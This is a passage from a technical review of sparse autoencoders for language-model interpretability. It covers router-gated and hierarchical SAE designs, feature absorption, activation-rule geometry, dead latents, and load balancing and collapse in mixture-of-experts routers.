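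Shi and colleagues also did some of the gating before training, by excluding layers 0 to 2 and 12 to 15, seven of the model's 16. They reasoned that early layers mostly assemble words from tokens, while late layers specialise in predicting the next token. A learned router can't recover a feature that is readable only in the excluded layers.

The fixed-layer baseline used layer 11, the deepest of the routed layers and probably one of the hardest to reconstruct. The experiments did not include a fixed-layer SAE at layer 3 or layer 7. If the router chose one shallow layer almost every time, as it did when Zeng and colleagues retrained RouteSAE, the 22.5% difference could come from comparing that layer with layer 11 and have little to do with routing.

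The router's U-shaped weight profile, which peaks at the shallowest and deepest layers, would rule this out if it showed how often each layer was chosen. Shi and colleagues do not specify whether it shows that or average probabilities, but elsewhere they use "routing weight" for a value that every layer has on each token, which suggests average probabilities.

The RouteSAE paper's examples are more persuasive. The paper attributes latents for "more X than Y" and for maximal effort to deeper layers, which would be surprising if the router had almost always picked layer 3. A count of the layers at which each latent fired would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. It also gives the proportions of word-level and sentence-level latents only for RouteSAE, so readers can't tell whether the extra latents are the sentence-level ones that a shallow router would tend to hide.

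RouteSAE did far worse when Shi and colleagues replaced the plain sum of activations in its router with an attention mechanism. At k = 64, the number of interpretable latents fell from 4,194 to 320, less than a tenth of the fixed-layer baseline's count. Ratings fell to between 3.59 and 3.91 across the values of k, and substituting the SAE's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions more. If the new router assigned lower probabilities, the fixed threshold could explain some of the missing latents, but it wouldn't obviously explain the worse predictions. A learned router can evidently do far better or far worse than a fixed layer, depending on how it combines its inputs.

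### Parent latents as gates

The hierarchical SAE that Muchane and colleagues designed reads one layer and puts its gate inside the dictionary. It first runs an ordinary TopK step over a set of parent latents. Each parent that survives then opens a small dictionary of child latents:

x̂ = sum over active parents j of [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Pⱼx) ]

The term zⱼdⱼ is the parent's strength multiplied by its direction, as in a standard SAE. Pⱼ maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where SAEⱼ picks the best match among the parent's 16 or 64 children. Uⱼ then maps the result back. For a corgi, the parent supplies the "dog" direction, and the child supplies what distinguishes a corgi from dogs in general.

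With this arrangement, a very large dictionary takes little compute to run. With 16,384 parents and 16 children each, the SAE stores 262,144 children. At k = 32, it evaluates only 512 of them per token.

The loss trains the parents in their own right:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1·‖x − x̂ₚ‖² + smaller penalties

Here x̂ₚ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Without this second term, a parent could lower the loss just by opening a useful dictionary, even if its own direction described nothing. The second term rewards parents that reconstruct the activation well by themselves. If the SAE then fails to find the right child, it loses detail but can still detect "dog".

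Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. Adding children improved reconstruction at every dictionary size tested. The version with 64 children per parent matched a larger standard SAE with a quarter of the compute. It also showed fewer signs of absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one.

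Another test used 1,000 English passages and their translations into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 in a standard SAE, and the overlap was higher for all six language pairs. More of the latents therefore seem to track meaning rather than a particular language.

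The paper also gives examples of concepts that the gated SAE captured and the standard one did not. On a passage about the creator of the Smurfs, the hierarchical SAE activated a latent for comic books. None of the 32 active latents in a standard SAE with 16,384 latents captured that context, and the closest was for parts of artists' names. On a passage about audience figures, the hierarchical SAE had a child latent for specific ratings agencies such as Nielsen, while the standard SAE had only a generic latent for ratings and rankings. These examples were selected, but they are direct evidence for the second view because the additional latents represent recognisable concepts.

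*Digging Deeper* tested a similar two-level SAE against labels withheld from training. The data were synthetic images of kitchens, and the concepts included ingredients such as apples and variants such as red apples. In every run, more than half of the withheld variants had a match, but some may not have. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the discovered concepts. Its average ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants. These averages exclude concepts without an adequate match, so they measure how well the second model could learn the concepts the SAE found, not how many the SAE missed.

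Well under 1% of the hierarchical SAE's latents were dead, meaning they failed to fire in a million tokens. Muchane and colleagues credit this to a penalty that discourages overlap between parents, not to the hierarchy. Their standard SAEs had about as few dead latents when trained with the extra loss that Gao and colleagues introduced for this problem.

The penalty applies only to parents, and there is no separate figure for children, which have fewer chances to fire. With 32 of 16,384 parents active per token, the average parent fires on about one token in 500. If each parent has 16 children, the average child fires on about one token in 8,000.

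When a parent latent is inactive on a token, its children can't activate and receive no training signal from that token. Suppose the "dog" latent ranks 33rd on a token about a corgi. In a standard SAE, a "corgi" latent could still enter the top 32 on its own score. In the hierarchical SAE, it can't activate unless "dog" does, however strongly it matches the token. Keeping only one child per parent causes a milder loss. A token about both a divorce and an engagement can activate only one of those two children under "marriage".

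The gate prevents absorption, in which "corgi" fires but its parent feature, "dog", does not. However, the gate also lets an inactive parent hide a child's concept. Muchane and colleagues measured absorption but not how often this hiding occurs, so the net effect on coverage is unknown.

### A router the model already has

NR-SAE (Bistras and Johnson, October 2026) reuses the router at block 15 of 30 in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each expert has a dictionary of 512 latents, at most four of which are used to reconstruct that expert's output. Eight experts process each token, so each token uses at most 32 latents.

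They compared this design with three controls that also allowed 32 latents per token. Two ignored which experts had run and assigned dictionaries by router weight, so the first dictionary always handled the expert with the highest weight, the second handled the next, and so on. The third kept NR-SAE's architecture but shuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every text sequence. The results below are averages over three seeds after ten million training tokens.

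| Version | Latents stored | Latents scored per token | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| By rank, wide | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
| By rank, narrow | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| Shuffled experts | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

The wide control is the most informative for the dispute about gates because it stored as many latents as NR-SAE but scored all of them on every token. It still explained less of the variance, so a gate that leaves most latents unscored can improve a reconstruction if it leaves out the right ones. The shuffled control, which had the same gate but no stable link between experts and dictionaries, did worst. NR-SAE also did best on a harder version of the task, predicting each expert's output from its input. It explained 0.432 of the variance, compared with 0.347, 0.371 and 0.118 for the controls in the same order.

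Part of this advantage is built into the architecture. Each expert's output can vary in at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran limits where its output can lie, even before training. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much this contributes. Training also lasted only 611 updates, and the wide control might do better with a longer run or its own settings. However, NR-SAE's lead over the wide control grew during training, from about 0.028 after two million tokens to 0.038 after ten million.

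The researchers had consulted the evaluation data during earlier development and knew NR-SAE's results before they trained the controls, both of which could also favour NR-SAE.

The experiment does not support the argument that gates save computation. NR-SAE scored a sixteenth as many latents as the wide control but took 10% to 12% longer to train. Bistras and Johnson suspect that overheads in their implementation caused the slowdown.

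The untested questions matter more for coverage. The experiments did not test whether people can interpret the latents, whether the same feature recurs in several dictionaries, or how the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. NR-SAE left 48% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows which concepts are in that part. The experiments also covered only one layer of one model and had no control that reconstructs the experts' combined output with a single dictionary.

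The most relevant test still missing for the second view is a learned router over the same 128 dictionaries. If the learned router matched NR-SAE's 0.518, SAEs could learn to divide up their dictionaries about as usefully as Gemma's router does. If it fell toward the shuffled control's 0.387, the benefit would come from Gemma's router specifically, and NR-SAE's result would be little evidence for learned routers.

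## The case that features go missing with or without a router

An SAE without a router still selects among its latents, because only a few are active on each token in any design, and training shapes both the latents and the rule that chooses among them. On the third view, this selection accounts for most missing features, and routing is a minor cause. This view has better evidence than its rivals in one respect, because several research groups have tested SAEs against labelled concepts or synthetic features with known directions. But those SAEs had no router, so the results measure how much goes missing without one, but not how much a router would add.

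### A separate gate for every latent

Before TopK, most SAEs set negative scores to zero, a rule known as ReLU, and limited the number of active latents through a penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the latents' strengths)

Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty has coefficient λ = 1. A latent with the right direction and strength f has a loss of (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5. The SAE therefore reconstructs the feature at half its true strength, even though f = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to correct this effect, known as shrinkage.

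For each latent, the Gated SAE computes two quantities from the same direction w:

gate = 1 if w·(x − b) + g > 0, otherwise 0

strength = max(0, c·w·(x − b) + m)

The latent's output is the gate's value, 0 or 1, multiplied by the strength. Each latent has its own learned g, c and m. The penalty applies only to the gate's score, so it no longer pulls down the strength. Because a step from 0 to 1 provides no gradient, the loss has an extra term that trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

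Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct equally well. To see how much of the improvement came from fixing shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. That removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the improvement, so most of it came from better directions. The old penalty had evidently distorted the directions as well as the activation strengths. Pressure on which latents are selected can therefore change which concepts an SAE learns, even without a router.

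With a shared direction, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on each latent, a rule called JumpReLU. If a latent's threshold is 1, a score of 0.9 gives an output of zero and a score of 1.1 gives 1.1, so a weak feature can still disappear. But closing one gate doesn't affect the other latents, whereas a router excludes a whole dictionary or layer at once.

### Every activation rule presumes a geometry

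Thresholds and TopK also differ in the shape of the region where a latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each shape implies an assumption about how the model arranges its concepts, and that an SAE will miss concepts that don't fit the assumption.

| Rule | Where a latent fires | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
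| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | In a union of wedge-shaped regions | Those that differ in direction and have equal numbers of dimensions |

The Gated SAE falls under the JumpReLU row, because its gate and strength use the same direction.

Their first experiment used clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs each had a latent that matched a far cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1. On a near cluster, no latent in either SAE exceeded 0.5. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, which scores each latent by the distance between the activation and a learned prototype. It reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters, so the other SAEs failed because of their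 activation rules, not because the data lacked information.

The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The smallest cluster reached 80% at k = 8. A TopK SAE with k = 32 could therefore reach 80% on at most three of the five clusters, and it would activate as many latents for the 6-dimensional cluster as for the 126-dimensional one. The other SAEs activated more latents for clusters with more dimensions and reached 80% on nearly all the clusters across settings.

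These losses are systematic, because a new random seed doesn't change the shape of the regions. It's less clear how much they matter in language models. The synthetic concepts were mutually exclusive, while a token in real text usually carries several concepts at once. The multidimensional concepts researchers have identified also tend to have few dimensions. The days of the week, for example, occupy a plane. In a test on images, SpaDE again had the best-matching latents, but each of the four SAEs had only 200 latents.

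A router doesn't remove the assumption, since every expert dictionary applies the same activation rule. The router may also add a second assumption. If it computes one linear score per expert and picks the highest, each expert receives a region of inputs with flat boundaries, and a concept that lies across a boundary is split between two dictionaries.

### Stronger latents push out weaker ones

In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive score does not fire if at least k other latents have higher scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026).

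Their example has three latents, k = 2 and an input x that is a single number. Latent 1 always scores 1, latent 2 scores x + 2, and latent 3 scores 2 − x.

| x | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Latent 1 matches all three inputs equally well, but it is inactive when x is between −1 and 1 because both other latents score higher there. Someone who looked only at its output would conclude that its concept was absent for those values of x.

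Interference can also make a latent more accurate. If competition silences a latent on 5 tokens that contain its concept and on 20 where it would have been a false alarm, the latent makes 15 fewer errors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs on 15 labelled concepts (ten kinds of image and five review ratings). For 12 of the 15, the best detector across both types of SAE was a single TopK latent.

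They also measured the effect in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens labelled by first letter. They looked at tokens where the general latent for the letter did not fire but a more specific latent did, such as one for a word or word fragment. In TopK SAEs with k = 20, the letter latent had a positive score on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a randomly chosen latent. In most of these cases, the TopK ranking had therefore excluded a latent that would otherwise have fired.

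But the letter latents were rarely close to the cut-off at larger k. When k was 80 or more, their median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger k would have recovered few of them. Ordinary crowding is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, which suggests that training had lowered the letter latent's score on exactly these tokens.

### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

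Training favors this when one concept (the child) implies another (the parent), as "short" implies "starts with S". In the earlier example of absorption, the S latent stays off on "short", and the "short" latent supplies the S direction instead. This gives the same reconstruction as using two separate latents, but with one fewer active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that a penalty on strength favors it.

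Their proof uses a parent feature and a child feature at right angles to each other, both with strength 1. A number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The child's latent adds δ units of the parent's direction to the reconstruction, and the parent's latent weakens by δ whenever the child is present. The two changes cancel, so the reconstruction stays perfect. The average total strength is

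P(parent alone) + P(parent and child)·(2 − δ)

If the parent appears alone on 20% of tokens and with the child on 5%, the total falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. The penalty therefore favours complete absorption however rare the child is, as long as it sometimes occurs.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, more general feature, the SAE learned a latent for the general feature that stayed off whenever the latent for the specific one was on.

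TopK has no strength penalty, but absorption still frees one of the k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs, and in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. This is a difficulty for the second view, in which larger dictionaries are among the main benefits of routing.

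Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but can make individual latents less specific. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that absorption affected 22% to 32% of the tokens that a labelled probe classified correctly when k, the number of active latents per token, was 20 to 40. It affected at most 2.4% when k was 160 or more. At k = 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half the tokens of about nine letters on average, so it no longer identified any one of them.

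An absorbed concept still reaches the model through the SAE's output, even though someone reading the S latent would miss it. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the direction of a probe for S as the S latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of S information. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. After they removed the S component from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

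In real SAEs, a general latent can also lose tokens to latents that are not its proper children. In one SAE, the "starts with S" latent missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them went to a latent for the fragment "st", which is not a proper child because it also fired on "estanding". Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that the encoder directions of specific and general latents were nearly at right angles, whereas the proof implies a cosine similarity of about −0.71 at complete absorption. The two results are compatible if many latents each absorb a little. With 100 absorbed children, the similarity to each would be only about −0.1, and most absorbing latents took only about 1% of the tokens that the general latent missed.

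Some apparent misses occurred on words whose first letter the model itself represented only weakly, so the SAE wasn't hiding a concept. Latents for letters often failed on words from other languages, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". In the most common type of case, the labelled probe also did poorly on the missed tokens, with a median accuracy of 0.36 against 0.97 on the tokens that the latent covered. An audit without the probe would have counted these misses as failures of the SAE.

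### When it pays to merge a whole family

Pressure to use few latents can also make an SAE drop specific concepts and keep only the general one. For example, it may represent apples, bananas and pears only through a latent for fruit. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculated when this pressure favors that outcome. They also use the word "absorption", but for this collapse of specific concepts into the general one.

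In their model, each child's direction is the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length a. The SAE pays λ for every active latent, whatever its strength. If m children are present, the two options cost:

separate child latents: λm

one parent latent: λ + a²m

The separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, while the parent latent loses every child's own part. The parent is at least as cheap when

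λ ≥ a²m / (m − 1)

With a² = 0.25 and three children present, the boundary is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with separate latents and 1.05 with the parent. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the parent has the lower loss. The boundary falls as more children appear together, and it is lower for children that differ little from each other. Fine distinctions among many children that appear together should therefore be the first to disappear.

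The formula predicted the switch to within about 5% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that check compared the two costs directly and didn't train an SAE. When the researchers trained SAEs, the switch came within one step of the predicted value in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model is weaker. For SAEs on Pythia-160m, the researchers preregistered a prediction that families with a higher boundary would show less absorption, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and family size explained most of it. They then developed a different measure, based on how closely the dictionary's directions matched parents and children. They fixed its definition before testing it on new families, and the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. These results do provide support, but only with a measure chosen after the first one had failed.

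*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) casts doubt on whether training reaches the lowest-loss solution. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features could occur only together with a parent feature. No SAE recovered all the features, and none merged a pair. Of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent, only 215 met the study's standard, a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster method across a wider range of settings, also produced no full recovery and no merge.

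This is the most extreme example supporting the third view. Almost every feature lacked a closely matching latent even though there was no router, and the reconstruction error didn't reveal this. But the result may have little bearing on current SAEs. Between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on a typical input, 10 to 28 times the true share of active features, so these SAEs were hardly sparse. A TopK SAE with a small k can't learn such a solution. The experiment also didn't use the usual remedies for dead latents.

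### Concepts that curve

Some concepts may have no single direction that a latent could represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. When they moved an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the manifold's shape affects the output.

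An SAE can represent such a shape in two useful ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and their relative strengths give the position along it. In what they call tiling, each latent covers a short stretch, such as one day. In practice they mostly found a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution, with many redundant latents that vary in how selective they are.

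The number of active latents, k, affects which outcome occurs. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with k near 4. At lower k, they split the shapes across latents that also served unrelated shapes, and at higher k, the latents became redundant. No single k is likely to suit every shape in a real model. TopK had much the same difficulty with clusters of unequal dimension.

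The information is usually present in the output, as it is with absorption, but no single latent captures it. This could also explain some of the instability between training runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents share a stable subspace, which fits that explanation.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered many of the shapes afterwards by analysing which latents tended to fire together and which tended to exclude each other. In the synthetic data, the resulting groups matched the true shapes. A router that picks one expert per token could undermine this method. If the latents for Monday and Thursday belonged to different experts, they would never fire together, but the same would be true of any two latents in different experts, such as those for Monday and chess notation. Mutual exclusion would then be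 little evidence that two latents belong to the same concept, which could make an otherwise recoverable concept much harder to find.

### Latents that die and latents that never form

A dictionary can also lose concepts because some of its latents die. Dead latents receive no gradient, so they can't improve, while the active latents keep adapting to the data.

Gao and colleagues start with the encoder matched to the decoder, so every latent initially responds to the direction it can reconstruct. They also add an auxiliary loss, which later gives dead latents the gradient they lack. A third remedy, resampling, gives dead latents new weights during training, often based on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

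A revived latent doesn't necessarily learn the concept that was missing. The auxiliary loss is an average over tokens, so common errors dominate it, and the latent may become another variant of a frequent concept. A low share of dead latents therefore shows that most of the dictionary is in use, but not that it covers the model's concepts.

Dead latents and idle experts both go untrained because they aren't selected. With 16 experts of 1,024 latents each, one idle expert would leave 6.25% of the latents dead, close to the 7% in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. Neither figure shows that a concept is missing, because the remaining latents may have learned it. But a TopK SAE still scores its dead latents on every token, so they can become active again if other latents' scores fall, and an auxiliary loss can train them individually. The latents in an idle expert get no scores, and the usual auxiliary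 loss doesn't train them unless the designer also runs that expert. The comparison fails for routers that choose between layers, because live latents can learn what a dead one would have learned, but not a concept that is absent from the layer they read.

A concept missing from an SAE's training data can lack its own latent and still be partly detectable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on images with every picture of the tench, a fish, removed. When the training data included the tench, a single TopK latent detected it with an F1 of 0.98. Without it, the best combination of latents reached 0.80. In ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, and the combination found only 61% of the tench images. Someone reading the latents one at a time would be unlikely to notice a concept that only a combination of them detects.

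### Whether a router adds its own loss

The losses without a router are large enough to make the third view plausible. Absorption alone can affect almost a third of a concept's tokens in a large, very sparse dictionary. On the ten kinds of image, a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on the labels and scored on the same images, but the gap is still wide. With this much already missing, few users would notice if a router hid one more concept in a hundred.

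But even if SAEs with and without a router miss the same number of concepts, the losses may not be equally serious. An absorbed concept or a fragmented curve remains in the SAE's output, where a more careful analysis can find it. If a router reads a layer that lacks the concept, no analysis of the output will recover it. The losses may also fall on different concepts. Absorption mainly affects general concepts with common special cases, whereas a router that favours shallow layers would hide what the model computes in deeper ones.

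Routing can also reduce some of the ordinary losses. The hierarchical SAE prevents a child latent from firing in place of its parent. Expert dictionaries might reduce rank interference, since a latent competes only with others in the same expert. If a letter latent ranked 500th overall and its stronger competitors were spread evenly over 16 experts, it would rank about 32nd in its own. But specialised experts would tend to group similar latents, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

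Testing whether a router hides features or they would go missing anyway requires pairs of SAEs that differ only in the router. The SAE without a router would score every latent on every token if the router chooses among dictionaries, or read every layer if it chooses among layers. Training each pair twice, once with TopK and once with a threshold on each latent, would also show whether changing the activation rule affects more concepts than removing the router does.

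The comparison has to track individual concepts, because totals can mislead. Suppose that, out of 100 concepts that a probe can read, the SAE without a router misses 30 and the SAE with a router misses 33. If the 33 include all of the original 30, the router has hidden three more. If the two sets share only 20, the routed SAE misses 13 concepts that the other detects and detects 10 that the other misses. Each version also needs training runs with several random seeds. Under the third view, adding a router should change the set of missing concepts little more than changing the seed does. Under the first view, an additional group of concepts should go missing in nearly every run with a router and rarely in runs without one.

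Forcing the gates open can then show whether those concepts are missing from the dictionary or only from the output. Bistras and Johnson's wide control is close to the counterpart this test requires, but the share of variance explained can't show whether two SAEs miss the same concepts.

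## Whether routers collapse, and what balancing losses repair

Until someone trains such pairs of SAEs, most of the evidence about how learned routers behave comes from MoE models, where researchers have reported collapse since 2013. Current remedies spread inputs across experts very evenly, but an even spread is weak evidence about which concepts the experts have learned. The MoE results apply better to SAEs that route among dictionaries than to those that route among layers.

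### How a small lead grows

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, trained a network with two successive MoE layers of four experts each to classify handwritten digits at slightly shifted positions. With ordinary training, the gate gave larger weights to the experts that did best on the first few examples. Those experts then trained more, which increased their weights again, until they overpowered the others.

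They addressed this with a hard cap, keeping a running total of the weight each expert had received and setting an expert's weight to zero whenever its total exceeded the average by a fixed margin. Later they removed the cap and trained the network further. The first layer's experts divided the digits by position and the second layer's by class, and the network used every combination of experts. In this small network, a temporary constraint was enough to prevent collapse.

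Shazeer and colleagues instead added up each expert's weights over a batch and penalized the squared coefficient of variation of the totals (the standard deviation divided by the mean, then squared). Experts with equal totals can still receive different numbers of inputs, because ten inputs with a weight of 0.9 add up to as much as 90 inputs with a weight of 0.1. They therefore added a second penalty for unequal numbers of inputs.

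An expert's initial lead can arise by chance. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Experts* that random starting weights and random batches give experts different scores before the first training step. An expert whose initial probability is too low on every input may never receive a gradient.

### A threshold for collapse

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the feedback loop to one equation. Two experts each have a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities of selection. Selection raises an expert's score, while both scores constantly decay. When the steps are small, the difference y between the scores follows

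dy/dt = a·tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

Here a is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay, and h is any constant advantage that the data or the design gives to the first expert. T is the softmax temperature, and lowering it makes the choice more sensitive to the scores. Since tanh(y/2T) equals the difference between the two experts' shares of the inputs, the first term widens a lead and the second shrinks it.

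When the lead y is small, tanh(y/2T) is close to y/2T, so the lead grows if a > 2γT. With no built-in advantage, an even split is therefore stable up to a = 2γT. Above that threshold, the router settles into one of two lopsided states.

When γ and T are both 1, the threshold is a = 2. At a = 1.5, any lead one expert has shrinks to zero. At a = 3, even the smallest lead grows until one expert receives 93% of the inputs, and at a = 4 it receives 98%.

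A collapsed router is also hard to restore. At a = 4, the neglected expert needs a constant advantage of about 1.07 before the router switches to it. A smaller advantage changes the shares only slightly, and they return to their previous values once it is removed.

Kiselev represents balancing as negative feedback of strength ρ, which reduces a to a − ρ. At a = 4, a feedback of 1 lowers the favoured expert's share only from 98% to 93%, but a feedback of 2 restores an even split. Kiselev saw a similar pattern in a small trained network that sent each input to one of two experts and had a built-in bias toward one of them. Weak balancing penalties barely changed the imbalance, but stronger ones reduced it substantially.

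For N experts, the even split becomes unstable at a = NγT. Adding experts raises this threshold, but the formula covers only small disturbances. For four experts at a = 3.5γT, below the threshold of 4γT, the same equations have a second stable state in which one expert receives about 84% of the inputs. A large enough disturbance could therefore still make a balanced router collapse.

The model's main simplification is to give each expert the same score for every input. A real router scores each token separately, so one expert can score highest on computer code and another on French. Kiselev presents the equation as one possible mechanism of collapse, and notes that routers that make hard choices can also leave an expert with no inputs, which is much harder to recover from.

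### How a router and its experts develop together

The scores of a real router depend on the input because each expert has its own vector in the router, and the score is the dot product of that vector with the token's activation, x. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that training changes this vector and the selected expert's input weights along the same direction:

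gradient for the expert's router vector = c·x

gradient for each row of the expert's input weights = d·x

The numbers c and d differ, but both updates are multiples of x, so over many tokens the router vector and the expert's weights both become weighted sums of the activations the expert has processed. The researchers call this geometric coupling. If a few Basque sentences happen to reach expert 5 early on and it handles them well, its router vector and weights move toward the activations for Basque. Expert 5 then gets a higher score on the next Basque sentence and responds to it more strongly.

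Coupling therefore limits an expert's lead to certain kinds of input, so the same loop can produce either specialisation or collapse. In Ahrac and colleagues' derivation, an unselected expert's router vector receives no gradient from the prediction loss, because the softmax covers only the selected experts. If the softmax covers all experts, the unselected experts' router vectors do receive a gradient, but the experts themselves still receive none from that token.

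The researchers checked the prediction in three trained models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three, higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the selected experts. In OLMoE, they then removed the component along the router vector from the experts' inputs, one layer at a time, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing comparable directions.

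They also built a router with no trained weights, called a K-Means router. It keeps a running average of the activations each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's activation, with a small correction for uneven load. A model trained with this router predicted text almost as well as one with a learned router, so much of what a router learns seems to be a summary of the inputs it has already sent to each expert.

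### The Switch loss

The usual way to interrupt the loop is the load-balancing loss from the Switch Transformer, a language model that sends each token to a single expert. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, define it as

loss = α·N·(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

where N is the number of experts and the sum runs over all of them. For each expert, f is the fraction of tokens in the batch that the router sends to it, and P is the average probability that the router gives it. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

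Four experts might have f = 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and P = 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The product of f and P is 0.385 for the first expert and 0.015 for each of the others, so the sum is 0.43. Multiplying by four, the number of experts, gives 1.72 before the factor α. If every f and P were 0.25, the result would be 1.

The fractions f come from counting, so they provide no gradient, and training changes only the probabilities P. The slope of the loss with respect to P is α·N·f, which is 2.8α for the busy expert and 0.4α for each of the others. Training therefore moves probability away from experts in proportion to their load. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training loss.

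The value of this loss is a poor measure of collapse. If a router gives the first expert a probability of 0.2503 on every token and the other three 0.2499 each, every token goes to the first expert, yet the loss is only 1.0012. The gradient would still push the first expert's probability down, and a small drop would change which expert wins, but someone who monitored only the loss would see nothing wrong. The loss can even fall below 1 if an expert narrowly wins many tokens and has a very low probability on the rest.

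### Balancing with adjustable biases

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that the penalty forces a compromise. When they varied α, small values led to collapse and large ones made the model worse at predicting text, because the penalty's gradients can conflict with those of the prediction loss. Their alternative, which they call loss-free balancing, gives each expert a bias that counts only when the router picks the top experts:

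selection score = router score + b

After each batch, the method lowers b by 0.001 for every expert with more tokens than average and raises it by 0.001 for every expert with fewer. The weights on the selected experts' outputs still come from the original scores. If a token has a score of 0.50 for an overloaded expert and 0.48 for an underloaded one, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch, so the token switches experts after about ten batches. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2025 analysis, emphasises that the method needs only one update per step and adds nothing to the training gradients.

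Wang and colleagues measured imbalance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. The four-expert router above has an overload of 1.8, because its busiest expert's load of 0.7 is 2.8 times the average of 0.25. The table gives this measure alongside perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexities are comparable only within the same model size and study.

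| Study and model size | Balancing method | Overload of busiest expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Loss | 0.72 | 9.56 |
| Same | Biases | 0.04 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Loss | 0.52 | 7.97 |
| Same | Biases | 0.04 | 7.92 |
| Ahrac and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Loss | 0.53 | 20.54 |
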